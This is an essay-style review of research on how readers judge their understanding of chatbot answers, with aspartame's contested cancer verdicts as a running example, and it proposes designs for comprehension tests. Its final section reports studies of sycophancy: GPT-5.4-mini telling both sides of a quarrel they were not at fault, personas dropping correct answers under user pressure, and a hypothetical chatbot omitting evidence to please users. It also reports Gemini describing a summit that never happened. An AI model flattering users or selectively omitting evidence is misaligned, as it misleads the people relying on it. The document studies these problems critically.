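In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people overrate their grasp of how everyday things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the same effect, describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. For four of these, they then wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. When they rated themselves again, they gave lower ratings than at the start.

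Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as national capitals), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Keil (2003) argues in *Folkscience* that people get by with a rough framework of how things work and rely on others for the rest.

Understanding a dispute between experts is probably more like knowing how a zip works than like knowing the name of a capital city. To understand the two verdicts on aspartame, a reader has to connect the question each panel asked with the dose and the weaknesses of the studies. She may remember both verdicts and mistake that for understanding why they differ.

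She may also answer an easier question than the one on the form. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works but only wants to know how to pair it with a phone. Similarly, a reader who rates her understanding of the aspartame question may be rating how sure she is about what to drink, and the one-sided answer leaves her very sure. This fits Gehlbach's finding that people who read half the arguments felt as well informed as people who read them all.

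Researchers can test for an illusion of understanding by asking readers to rate their knowledge of the dispute, explain it, and then rate themselves again. A lower second rating doesn't necessarily mean that readers found a gap in what they knew about aspartame. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found in three preregistered studies that people reported knowing less about how snow forms after they had tried to explain how a zip works. Trying to explain anything may make people more modest. A study that uses this method therefore needs a second group that explains something unrelated, and only the extra drop in the first group's ratings counts as evidence about aspartame. Marking the readers' explanations is simpler than adding this comparison.

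### What people learn from chatbots

People's ratings of their own understanding can still be higher where their actual understanding is higher. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun of the University of Pennsylvania describe seven experiments they ran with 10,462 participants. They randomly assigned people to research a topic with a chatbot or an ordinary web search. One topic was how to grow a vegetable garden, according to Science News' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's superficial*.

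In Melumad and Yun's study, people who used a chatbot came away with shallower knowledge, by their own account, and wrote less informative text afterwards. Their own reports agreed with the other measures, so the study doesn't show that chatbot users overestimate what they have learned. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow* adds that the difference remained when both groups got identical facts, and when ChatGPT supplied web links. Melumad and Yun think a ready-made summary keeps people from finding and combining the sources themselves. If so, a source-aware answer has the same weakness, because it is also a summary, and adding links won't fix it.

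Other research suggests that self-reports may not match test results. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement but did worse on a test than students who used traditional methods. A researcher who had only the questionnaire would have drawn the wrong conclusion about learning, although feeling engaged isn't the same as believing you understand.

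Ratings of understanding may also reflect how much people like a text overall. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people looked at charts of how an AI system reaches its decisions, with or without an explanation written by a language model. The explanations significantly raised both perceived understanding and perceived trust, but neither rating measures whether people understood the system more accurately.

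*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured accuracy directly. Participants judged an AI system's solutions to problems, and some of the solutions were wrong. Among people who thought they might solve a problem given more time, those who saw points for and against the solution were the most accurate and the least likely to accept a wrong one. This is encouraging for answers that give several positions, although the problems had correct solutions and the aspartame dispute has no agreed answer.

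### A test for a contested question

A test should cover what each side claims, which evidence supports it, how credible the sources are, how far experts agree, and what remains unknown. For aspartame, the five items might be:

| Covers | Question | Correct answer | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | What did JECFA conclude in 2023? | The evidence of a cancer link in humans was unconvincing, and the daily limit should stay the same | Aspartame may cause cancer, so the daily limit should be lower |
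| Evidence | What did the three studies of liver cancer in humans find? | People who drank artificially sweetened beverages had a higher risk, overall or in important subgroups | Giving people aspartame raised their risk |
| Credibility | What is the dispute about JECFA's panel? | Campaigners object to six members' ties to an industry-linked institute, and the WHO says those members had not been active in it for at least ten years | Six members were working for Coca-Cola at the time |
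| Agreement | How did the two panels view the human studies? | Both thought them too weak to show that aspartame causes cancer | IARC saw proof of harm and JECFA saw proof of safety |
| Unknowns | What did the human studies leave open? | Whether aspartame itself explains the higher risk | Only how many cans it takes to cause cancer |

Each wrong answer is something a hurried reader might believe. The real test would add two more wrong answers per item and an "I don't know" option. Researchers should count "I don't know" responses separately from wrong answers and ask how sure readers are, because a reader who ticks "I don't know" is uninformed, while one who confidently believes that IARC found proof of harm may have been misled by the chatbot's answer.

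The one-sided reply from the start of the report contains the answer to only one of these questions, the one about the evidence. Its readers will almost certainly do worse on the other four. That is a fair result if the aim is to measure how well each reply informs people about aspartame, but it doesn't show which reply is more clearly written. To compare clarity, researchers should look at the evidence question alone. They also need scores from people who read no reply, since some people will already know about the daily limit.

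Readers can get all five right by remembering phrases, so it helps to add a question about a new case, such as "IARC puts another sweetener in the same class as aspartame. Is it equally risky?" The answer is that we can't tell, because the classes don't measure the size of the risk. A reader who has understood why IARC and JECFA differ can work this out even if the reply never mentioned it.

### What British chatbot users believed

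Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) measured beliefs instead of ratings in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*. They first surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election. About 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had recently used a chatbot for political information, and 87% of them thought the replies were accurate. The team then tested what people learn from researching political topics this way.

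In the main trial, 1,147 people each researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19). Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral, and the others used a search engine. The two topics a participant didn't research served as a comparison. Before and after their research, participants used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with statements from a list of eight true and eight false ones per topic.

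Research helped a little. In the chatbot group, agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points and agreement with false ones fell by 0.18. In the search engine group, agreement with true statements rose by 0.08 and agreement with false ones fell by 0.10. Using a statistical model, the team estimated the benefit of research at 0.26 and the difference between chatbots and search at 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13.

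The title's "as effectively" is a little too strong. The team decided beforehand that a difference within ±0.05 would be negligible, and they treat the fact that their interval encloses this range as evidence of equivalence. But showing equivalence normally requires the interval to lie inside the range. Their result is compatible with no difference, but also with a modest advantage for either tool.

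A follow-up with 1,711 people came close to testing one-sided answers. In one version, the team told GPT-4o to argue for a randomly chosen side, using only accurate information and logical arguments. In another, they told it to say what people wanted to hear. Neither instruction detectably changed belief in true and false statements compared with ordinary GPT-4o (0.03, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.12).

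This should reassure people who fear that a slanted chatbot will make its users believe falsehoods, but averaging over all the true statements could hide the damage that selective facts do. Suppose a chatbot argues against immigration. Its user may become surer that housing asylum seekers costs more than £8 million a day, and less sure that European migrants have recently paid more in tax than they received in benefits. Both statements are on the list of true ones, so the two changes could cancel out in the average even though the user's view has become more lopsided. Researchers can detect this by recording which side each statement favours and scoring the two groups separately.

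### Scoring disputes about values

Luettgau and colleagues measured opinions separately from factual beliefs by also asking participants to rate statements with no correct answer, such as "Prison sentences should be harsher than they currently are". Doing research moved participants somewhat towards progressive views, to about the same extent with chatbots and search engines, but this shift can't be scored as learning or error.

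Even on a contested question, readers can be right or wrong about who argues what. If the question is whether cans of diet cola should carry a cancer warning, researchers could ask readers whether IARC recommends one (it doesn't). They could also ask whether someone could accept all of JECFA's findings and still want a warning. The correct answer is yes, because a person can think the evidence is weak and still prefer caution. A reader who says no has confused the factual dispute with the dispute about values.

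For a harder test, researchers can ask readers to write the best argument for the side they reject. People on that side then read each argument without knowing who wrote it and say whether they would accept it as their own. This shows whether an answer has left readers with a caricature of their opponents.

Items about who claims what need as much checking as other items. Luettgau and colleagues treat the statement that, according to some scientists, lockdowns did little to change death rates as false. Some researchers have publicly claimed this, whether or not they are right, so a well-informed participant who agreed with the statement would have lost marks.

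### Corrections that readers miss

An answer may contain the right information and still leave its readers with a false belief. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), by a team from the University of Washington and five other institutions, shows how easily this happens. The team turned exam questions into false statements and gave them to seven language models in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. Many of the prompts assumed the statement was true, such as a student's request for search terms to study it.

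The models objected in 65.3% of their replies to such requests, but often indirectly, with phrases like "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" instead of "is false". In 29.4% of replies, they mixed objections with praise or agreement, and most models tended to put the agreement first.

The team then tested the replies on 300 people, 100 each from English, German and Chinese speakers. (They left out Hindi and Yoruba because the models' replies in those languages didn't consistently sound natural.) Each person was randomly assigned to one kind of reply:

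- explicit refutation, with no praise or agreement
- indirect objections only
- praise or agreement, followed by an indirect objection
- praise or agreement only

Everyone read five replies to five false statements. They rated each statement's accuracy from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate") before and after reading the reply. To disguise the study's purpose, the team asked them to pick the three best search terms from each reply.

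Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the accuracy ratings. The paper shows the average changes only in a plot, but it reports the share of final ratings in which readers judged the false statement somewhat or very inaccurate. That share was 28.7% in English and 28.6% in German after indirect objections, and 46.7% and 43.8% after explicit refutation. In more than half of the final ratings, then, readers did not judge the statement inaccurate even after the reply had called it false.

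Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, only agreement followed by an indirect objection significantly changed beliefs. Culture may not explain this difference, because the Chinese speakers were also better educated and read different statements. Each condition had only about 25 people in each language, and individual reactions varied widely.

Length is one likely reason the corrections failed. Replies to requests of this kind averaged 46.7 lines, with objections in only two or three of those lines, and the content was technical. Participants were also looking for search terms, as a real student would be, rather than mistakes. But the team chose replies in which the relevant phrases appeared in the first fifth of the text, so many readers must have passed over an early objection or taken it for a minor quibble.

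Directness may not fully explain the better result either. The explicit replies contained several refutations, while the indirect ones had at most two lines of objections, so readers of the explicit replies also had more chances to notice the disagreement. An experiment could separate the effects of directness and quantity by changing only one sentence, from "is an oversimplification" to "is false".

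Participants also rated how clear and helpful each reply was. The team has released the data, so other researchers could check whether people who found a reply clear were more likely to notice its correction.

The same danger applies to source-aware answers, because their most important information is often a mild qualification. "Limited evidence" has a precise meaning to a toxicologist, but someone else may read it as "some evidence, so better avoid it". Neither panel concluded that a daily can of diet drink causes cancer, but readers of the source-aware aspartame answer have to work that out from the daily limit and the weaknesses of the studies. Stating this near the beginning would probably help them more than another detail about the panels.

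For the same reason, if information about a source doesn't change readers' beliefs, researchers shouldn't assume that they weighed and rejected it, because readers may never have taken it in. Researchers can use the credibility item in the test to tell these two cases apart.

### Comparing judged with tested understanding

Suppose readers of each aspartame answer rate their understanding from 1 to 5 and then take the five-item test. To compare the results, we can put both on a scale from 0 to 1:

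judged understanding = (rating − 1) / 4

tested understanding = correct answers / 5

With invented averages, the calculation looks like this:

| | One-sided answer | Source-aware answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rating (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Correct answers (out of 5) | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Judged understanding (0 to 1) | 0.775 | 0.70 |
| Tested understanding (0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Gap | 0.375 | 0.06 |

From the ratings alone, researchers would conclude that the one-sided answer explains the question slightly better, but its readers do worse on the test. The gap between how much readers think they understand and how much they can show is about 0.38 for the one-sided answer, compared with 0.06 for the source-aware answer.

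The calculation assumes, without good reason, that the same point on both scales means the same thing. A reader who gives a rating of 4 out of 5 isn't predicting that they would get 75% of the questions right. The gaps also depend on how hard the test is. If easier questions gave both groups one more correct answer, the gaps would fall to 0.175 and −0.14, and readers of the source-aware answer would seem to underestimate themselves. So a gap of 0.06 doesn't show that they judge themselves accurately.

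The difference between the two gaps is more dependable. It is 0.315 with either test, of which 0.24 comes from the test scores and 0.075 from the ratings. Even this difference can change if the questions suit one chatbot answer better than the other, or if many readers guess. With four options per item, guessing alone would give 1.25 correct answers on average. Correcting for guessing lowers the test scores to 0.20 and 0.52 and widens the gaps to about 0.58 and 0.18.

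These comparisons should be between whole groups of readers. If researchers select only the lowest scorers, they will find that most of them overrated themselves, partly because some were unlucky on the test. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that this effect, regression to the mean, explains some of the well-known finding that non-experts overestimate their abilities, though researchers disagree about how much.

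Researchers can avoid most of the trouble with scales by asking readers after the test, "How many of the five questions do you think you got right?" A reader who says four but scored two has overestimated her result by two questions, and nobody has to convert a rating into a test score. But seeing the questions may have shown her how much she didn't know, so researchers should also collect the ordinary rating of understanding before the test begins.

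## Isolating the effect of information about sources

If readers of the source-aware aspartame answer do better on the test, we still won't know which part of the answer helped them. It could be a link, a name, or a remark about industry ties. The two-by-two design can't settle this because it treats source-credibility context as a single ingredient. Studies of chatbot "sources" often have the same problem, since the word can refer to at least four things that an answer might add:

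| What the answer adds | Example |
|---|---|
| A citation | The evidence that aspartame causes cancer in humans is unconvincing (link). |
| The source's name | According to JECFA, the evidence that aspartame causes cancer in humans is unconvincing. |
| A description of the source's credibility | According to JECFA, a UN committee on food additives that reported no conflicts of interest, though campaigners dispute this, the evidence that aspartame causes cancer in humans is unconvincing. |
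| An admission of what is missing | The evidence that aspartame causes cancer in humans is unconvincing. This answer does not cover IARC's classification. |

A citation lets a reader check the claim if she opens it. A toxicologist will recognize the name JECFA, but most other people will need the description. The last version doesn't identify who made the claim, but it does indicate that there is more to know.

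### Telling readers which answer lacks sources

One small experiment tested citations and admissions side by side. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk two answers to the same question and asked which they trusted more. The workers then saw the same two answers with an explanation attached to each, and chose again. There were 30 questions, ten for each type of explanation:

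- **Source attribution:** the better answer came with a list of supporting passages, and the worse one with a notice that it had "no traceable origin".
- **Factual grounding:** the better answer linked each statement to a passage, and a notice on the worse one said that readers couldn't reliably check its claims.
- **Information coverage:** a note said that the better answer covered several aspects of the topic. The note on the worse answer said that it covered only one, and named something it might have missed.

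The workers made 300 comparisons. They trusted the better answer more in 84 of them without explanations and in 165 with explanations. In 69 comparisons, they went from trusting the worse answer more to trusting the better one more (27 of 100 for grounding, 23 of 100 for attribution and 19 of 100 for coverage). The number of comparisons in which they trusted the better answer more rose by 81, so at least 12 of the increase came from workers who had first trusted the two answers equally.

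That is a large change, but the experiment can't show how much of it the explanations caused. Only 21 workers took part, and six of them answered all 30 questions, supplying 180 of the 300 comparisons. Łajewska and Balog report no significance test, and a simple one would be misleading because it would treat those 180 judgements as coming from 180 people.

The study also had no group that chose twice without explanations. Some people change their minds when they reread two texts, and others may guess that a researcher who asks the same question again expects a different reply. The website let workers change their first choice, although the instructions told them not to.

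The notices are a bigger problem, because they made it nearly obvious which answer was worse. A worker who reads that one answer has no traceable origin and the other comes with a list of passages hardly needs to weigh any evidence. Surprisingly, the workers still didn't choose the better answer in 135 comparisons.

Workers who preferred the "worse" answer may have had good reasons. In the attribution and grounding questions, the model had written that answer from memory, without retrieving any documents. The researchers counted it as worse for that reason and told readers that it was not based on any retrieved documents, but it might still have been accurate. Workers often explained that they preferred an answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice, which is a sensible way to choose if both answers are correct.

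The ranking of the three explanation types is also unreliable. According to the paper's introduction, source attribution had the strongest effect on trust, but in its results grounding produced the most switches. If all three types worked equally well, differences as large as those among 27, 23 and 19 would still arise by chance about 40% of the time, even if every comparison were independent. The questions also differed by type. Those for attribution and grounding were mostly factual, while those for coverage involved complex or controversial topics and matters of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best.

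The workers' comments suggest that the importance of sources depends heavily on the kind of question. Sources often decided how workers judged answers to factual questions, and one worker wrote that an answer's quoted sources "look authoritative". Some workers dismissed sources on questions of opinion, with one writing that "Sources are not needed for subjective questions". Łajewska and Balog call these findings preliminary and don't say how many workers felt this way.

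If this attitude is common, information about the credibility of sources could have less effect on questions of value. For example, a reader may regard whether diet cola should carry warnings as a matter of opinion and skip the information about who is campaigning for them and who funds the campaigners, even though the campaigners' claims about tumours concern matters of fact.

### Reassurance without checking

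A citation can increase a reader's trust in an answer even if the reader never opens the citation. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* reports interviews with people in the United States and India who use chatbots at least once a week. The interviewers watched them use chatbots on a shared screen and went through some of their past conversations. Interviewees tended to take the presence of links as proof that an answer was accurate. One American said there was no need to check, because "you can always double check if you want to". Interviewees sometimes opened the list of sources or hovered over a link to see which site it led to, but few checked the sources every time.

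That remark makes some sense. A writer who gives her sources takes a risk, because anyone can check them, so readers have some reason to trust her even if they don't. The reasoning works less well for chatbots, which Seo and colleagues found often cite pages that don't support what they say.

CNTI found two main reasons people checked an answer: it contradicted what they already thought, or a mistake would have serious consequences. The first reason suggests that links will do little to protect people from one-sided answers they already agree with. A man who already distrusts sweeteners will probably accept the one-sided aspartame answer without opening a link, but check the source-aware answer carefully because it contradicts his view.

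Some interviewees also assumed that an answer linking to sources with different viewpoints must be neutral. Only one, an American, asked how much of an answer came from each source. He worried that 70% might come from Fox News and the rest from CNN. As CNTI says, the interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, but they do show how a list of links can make a one-sided answer look balanced.

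People's behaviour in an experiment gives a better idea of how often they check. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer that included links. The chatbot was right half the time. Participants could use any other source, and a button beside the chatbot opened a Google search for the question. With their consent, a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

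Checking depended much more on the person than on the question. Of the participants, 82 opened at least one page outside AI tools for every one of the six questions, and 63 never opened one. Almost nobody used the chatbot's own links, which made up 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened, though the search button may have drawn people away from them. People at home may well check less, because the button made checking unusually easy and participants knew that the extension was recording them.

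This seems to conflict with what people say about themselves. Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), and only 39 said they never verified a chatbot's answers. But checking can include asking another chatbot. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, only 13% of participants used no further source, if follow-up messages to the same chatbot count as a source. The two results are compatible if many people count a second AI answer as verification.

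Opening ordinary web pages didn't predict whether participants chose the right answer, but this is weak evidence against checking because the researchers had picked questions on which search results were confusing or contradictory. One asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot sometimes said the *Anopheles* mosquito, which isn't a single animal. The count of page visits also included pages of search results and pages that participants may not have read.

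Participants who consulted other AI tools chose the right answer more often overall. But when Yazan and colleagues looked only at cases where the chatbot was wrong, this advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. The other tools seem to have helped mainly by confirming answers that were already right.

Even trained readers can be careless about references. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had three academic researchers evaluate answers from four chatbots over three rounds. The evaluators tended to judge credibility by the number of references, whether or not these were relevant or genuine. When DeepSeek planned a journey to a meeting, the evaluators rated its answer mostly positively even though it gave no references for the connection it recommended. On other occasions, though, they marked an answer down for having few references.

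The study had only three evaluators, all members of the research team, so it can't show how common the habit is. It does suggest that expertise and a rating form aren't enough to prevent it. The study also shows why a respectable source may be worthless as support. The team asked Gemini about an "AI & Democracy Summit" that had never taken place. Gemini described the event, listed its outcomes, and cited credible documents on related subjects. Someone who judged the answer by the names of its sources would have found nothing wrong.

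### Names and descriptions

In an earlier experiment, Łajewska and Balog found that a source made little difference to how accurate people thought an answer was, even when the source supported a wrong answer. A larger project by researchers from the University of Copenhagen and Meta, which included the survey by Warren and colleagues, tested this on many more people.

In one experiment, 5,151 American adults each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. The answer was either right or wrong. In the wrong gardening answer, the chatbot recommended watering a snake plant every day. Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw a confidence rating in one of three formats, a row of source icons, or source icons with a sentence about how much the sources agreed. That sentence was either reassuring ("Plant experts agree on the best care for a snake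 plant") or cautious (not many sources gave the same instructions).

The source icons had little effect on people's ratings. Answers with icons alone averaged 3.79 for accuracy on a five-point scale, the highest of the groups that Warren and colleagues give figures for, but no two groups differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. People shown icons with a sentence about agreement gave the highest ratings for whether they had enough information to judge the answer. Their average of 3.50 was significantly higher only than the 3.34 from the group that saw a confidence rating in a speech bubble.

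The sentence about agreement comes closest of anything in these studies to describing credibility, since expert support is part of source-credibility context. But the averages for this group combine people who saw the reassuring sentence with people who saw the cautious one. If the first raised trust and the second lowered it, the effects would partly cancel out, and the group's averages would be close to those of the group that saw only icons.

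A further analysis separated the high-confidence and low-confidence messages, though it pooled the sentence with the three confidence ratings. The average accuracy ratings were:

| | Average accuracy rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| High-confidence message | 3.77 |
| Low-confidence message | 3.62 |
| Correct answer | 3.77 |
| Incorrect answer | 3.62 |

A reassuring message therefore raised ratings about as much as a correct answer did, though both effects were small, at 0.15 points. There was no sign that the messages worked differently on correct and incorrect answers, so a wrong answer with a reassuring message would have seemed roughly as accurate as a right answer with a cautious one. Even a small effect of the messages is a reason to worry about credibility descriptions that a chatbot writes without checking them.

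After people learned whether the answer was right, the differences between the types of indicator disappeared, and correctness had a very large effect on trust. Warren and colleagues conclude that people ultimately judge chatbots on accuracy. That is reasonable for physics problems, where someone can tell people the correct answer. Nobody can do that for a contested question, so readers may never revise their first impression.

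Naming a source can have a clearer effect when the source is the speaker. In a German experiment in February 2024, 1,059 people read the same information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, attributed either to a chatbot or to a professor with a name and title. On seven-point scales, they rated the professor as more trustworthy (5.64 compared with 5.11) and the professor's information as more credible (5.38 compared with 4.96). Because the wording was identical, the difference must be due to who was presented as the speaker.

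A chatbot might not gain as much trust by mentioning a professor. The people who trusted "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt" thought the professor was answering them, whereas readers of a chatbot's answer have to trust the chatbot to report the professor correctly. The experiment also changed more than one thing at once, because a professor is human as well as an expert. Comparing a professor with an unqualified person would isolate the effect of expertise.

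### Admitting what is missing

The notices about coverage in *Trust Me on This* test the effect of admitting an omission fairly directly. They produced the fewest switches, 19 out of 100, but this may be due more to the questions than to the notices. Readers can often see whether a discussion of Marvel films covers one film or several, so a notice adds little. A notice that named a missing safety limit could have a larger effect.

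The notices were also fairly specific, since each named a topic that the answer might have missed. Commercial chatbots usually carry a general disclaimer instead. The German team tested one in an earlier experiment, in October 2023, which showed 508 people a chatbot conversation about sunscreen. Half of them first read a disclaimer saying that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be poor. The disclaimer had no significant effect on trust in the chatbot or on the credibility of the information. It slightly lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity, but by less than the smallest difference the team had decided beforehand would matter.

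Many participants may not have taken in the disclaimer, since 55% failed a question about whether they had received information on the data sources. Excluding those participants didn't change the results much. The sunscreen information was also accurate and uncontroversial, so the disclaimer may have warned people about a problem they had no reason to suspect.

People's attitudes towards chatbots were much more strongly related to trust than the disclaimer was. Cohen's f, a standard measure of effect size, was 0.55 for these attitudes and 0.07 for the disclaimer, or about 23% and 0.5% of the variation in trust. Attitudes towards nanoparticles in sunscreen were also related to trust (f = 0.28). But participants reported both sets of attitudes after reading the conversation, so a good impression of the chatbot may have improved their attitudes as well as resulting from them.

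Researchers should measure attitudes towards chatbots and the topic before anyone reads an answer. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, but in a small study one group could easily contain more people who trust chatbots, and that difference could hide the effect of a sentence about JECFA's panel.

An admission could also increase trust. In one of eight interviews by Warren and colleagues, a participant saw a low-confidence label as a sign that the company was at least trying to be open. If many readers react like this, a chatbot could gain trust by admitting a trivial omission but not a serious one. The sentence "This answer does not discuss the taste of aspartame" may be true, but it might make a one-sided answer seem more candid without telling the reader anything useful. Researchers can test for this by comparing an admission of the most important missing fact with an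 admission of an unimportant one.

### Passages and explanations

If people rarely open links, a chatbot can show them the evidence directly, either by quoting the relevant passage or by explaining in its own words why the source supports the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these options in an experiment with 162 people, 54 in each group. Participants judged whether an AI system had correctly extracted 15 facts, such as a study's location or main finding, from three articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the extracted answers were wrong.

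One group could open the full article, the second saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model. The first three rows of this table come from the paper, and we can calculate the other two from them:

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
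| Answers that people accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Correct answers that people rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The three groups were about equally accurate overall, and the small differences between them weren't statistically significant. This hides a large difference in the kind of mistake they made. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, then

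share of wrong answers accepted = 0.5 + (share accepted − share judged rightly) / 0.6

For the explanation group, this gives 0.5 + (0.865 − 0.808) / 0.6 ≈ 0.60. People who read the model's explanations accepted about three in five of the wrong answers, compared with about one in five among people who read the paragraphs. The explanation group offset these errors by accepting nearly all the correct answers. If 30% of the answers had been correct instead of 70%, the same acceptance rates would have made it by far the least accurate group.

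The explanation group missed the most errors but did not report lower trust. All three groups trusted their supporting information about equally, at 5.5 to 5.7 on a seven-point scale. The explanation group trusted the AI's extracted answers most, at 5.4, compared with 4.1 for the group given the full article and 4.3 for the group given paragraphs.

However, the explanations were set up unfairly. Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify each answer, whether or not it was right, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it was or wasn't correct. In effect, people read a one-sided case believing it was an independent review, though the model sometimes pointed out an error anyway. A model instructed to look for mistakes would probably have helped people more, and the research described in the previous section, on solutions to problems, found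 that giving points for and against worked well.

When the answer was a list or summary, people with the full article did significantly better than people with the explanation. They also did somewhat better than people with the paragraphs. That difference could be due to chance, but three paragraphs may not contain everything that a summary draws on.

On a contested question, quoted passages can protect readers against misreporting but not against omission. A one-sided answer about aspartame could quote IARC's announcement word for word, and a reader who checked the quotation would feel reassured but still not know that JECFA had kept its daily limit. For quotations to help with omission, the chatbot has to quote both panels, and someone has to decide which paragraphs are representative.

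### Testing the description itself

None of these experiments varied the description of a source's credibility on a contested question. The studies of links and icons can show how people react to the appearance of evidence. The experiments that used a sentence about agreement or a named professor come closer, but both used topics with little real dispute. The studies of coverage notices can suggest how people would react to an answer that admits an omission, at least where the notice names what is missing. None of the experiments can show how people would react to a sentence about funding or conflicts of interest, which they may treat quite differently because it gives them a reason to suspect a motive.

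A direct test could keep the claim, the link and the name "JECFA" the same and change only the description of the source. One group would read no description. A second would read that JECFA reported no conflicts of interest among its experts, a third that campaigners object to six members' past ties to an industry-linked institute, and a fourth both facts. All four versions would be accurate, but the second and third would each give only one side of JECFA's credibility. Comparing them would also show how much a chatbot could influence readers by choosing which true facts to tell them about a source.

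Researchers would also need to know whether descriptions help readers tell stronger sources from weaker ones. If trust goes up, that could mean only that the extra detail looks impressive. Suppose experts have sorted a set of sources into strong and weak ones, and readers rate their trust in a claim from each on a five-point scale. The useful quantity is

benefit = (strong − weak, with descriptions) − (strong − weak, without descriptions)

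With invented averages, two possible outcomes are:

| | Strong sources | Weak sources | Difference | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No descriptions | 3.6 | 3.5 | 0.1 | |
| Descriptions reassure readers | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Descriptions inform readers | 3.7 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

In the first outcome, average trust rises from 3.55 to 3.95, and a developer who looked only at trust would adopt the descriptions even though readers learned nothing from them. In the second, average trust falls to 3.35, mostly because readers have become warier of weak sources, so a developer who wanted to maximise trust would reject the more useful version.

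If the benefit is near zero, readers may have missed the descriptions, as many people in the sunscreen experiment seem to have missed the disclaimer. The credibility item in the comprehension test can show whether readers noticed the descriptions.

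## Why a good rating does not show that an answer is honest

Suppose two chatbots give the same one-sided reply about aspartame. One searched and found only IARC's announcement. The other also found JECFA's report but left it out because its training had rewarded answers that fit the user's worries. Readers will rate the replies alike because the text is identical, yet only the first chatbot reported what its evidence supported.

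To judge whether an answer is honest, we have to compare what it conveys with what the system had reason to believe. This wording avoids the dispute over whether chatbots have beliefs. An answer conveys the conclusion a reader will naturally draw as well as its literal statements, so a true but selective answer can fail the comparison. What a system had reason to believe depends on the documents it retrieved and on how it answers when nobody is pushing it towards a conclusion. Readers normally see neither those documents nor those other answers. A toxicologist would notice that the reply omits JECFA, but she couldn't tell which of the two chatbots had found the report.

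A rating records how a reader reacted to an answer. It could be a rough guide to honesty if people reliably liked honest answers and disliked dishonest ones, but their reactions also depend on whether the answer agrees with them, how friendly and fluent it sounds, and how much they already trusted chatbots. In the German sunscreen experiment, for instance, trust was closely related to people's attitudes towards chatbots.

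Dishonest answers can therefore get high ratings, and honest ones low ratings. Suppose two flatmates quarrel, and each separately asks a chatbot which of them was at fault. It tells each of them that the other one was. Both are pleased, and someone who read only one of the conversations would find nothing wrong with it, but the chatbot can't have had good reason to give both verdicts. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran this test on 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum, each described from both sides. GPT-5.4-mini told both parties that they were not at fault in 24.6% of cases, and in 62.7% when it was instructed to put agreement first. Perhaps nobody was to blame in some of these conflicts, but that can't explain the increase.

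An honest answer can also get a poor rating. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to repair two faulty prediction models with a chatbot's help. One student believed that a model couldn't be overfitting (matching its training data too closely) because it used only six features. The chatbot correctly replied that the model was overfitting. The student ignored this advice and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability because of it.

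### More accurate and less trusted

Naveed and Fain compared accuracy and ratings more systematically by giving GPT-5.4-mini four personas. The objective persona was told to judge claims on their merits, keep to its answer unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason, and stay respectful. The soft-sycophantic persona supported the user and disagreed only gently. The hard-sycophantic persona put agreement ahead of accuracy. The baseline had no extra instructions.

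They first tested the personas without human participants. The questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, contained no hint of what the user thought. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the persona's answer and supported a different one.

| Persona | Correct on MMLU-Pro | Correct on TruthfulQA after pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% |
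| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The MMLU-Pro scores make this relevant to honesty. All four personas did about equally well when nobody pressed them, so the low scores under pressure probably come from abandoning good answers rather than from knowing less.

The personas faced the same kind of challenge and differed only in their instructions. Even if a sensible adviser should give a user's insistence some weight as evidence, an instruction to please the user doesn't make the user any more likely to be right.

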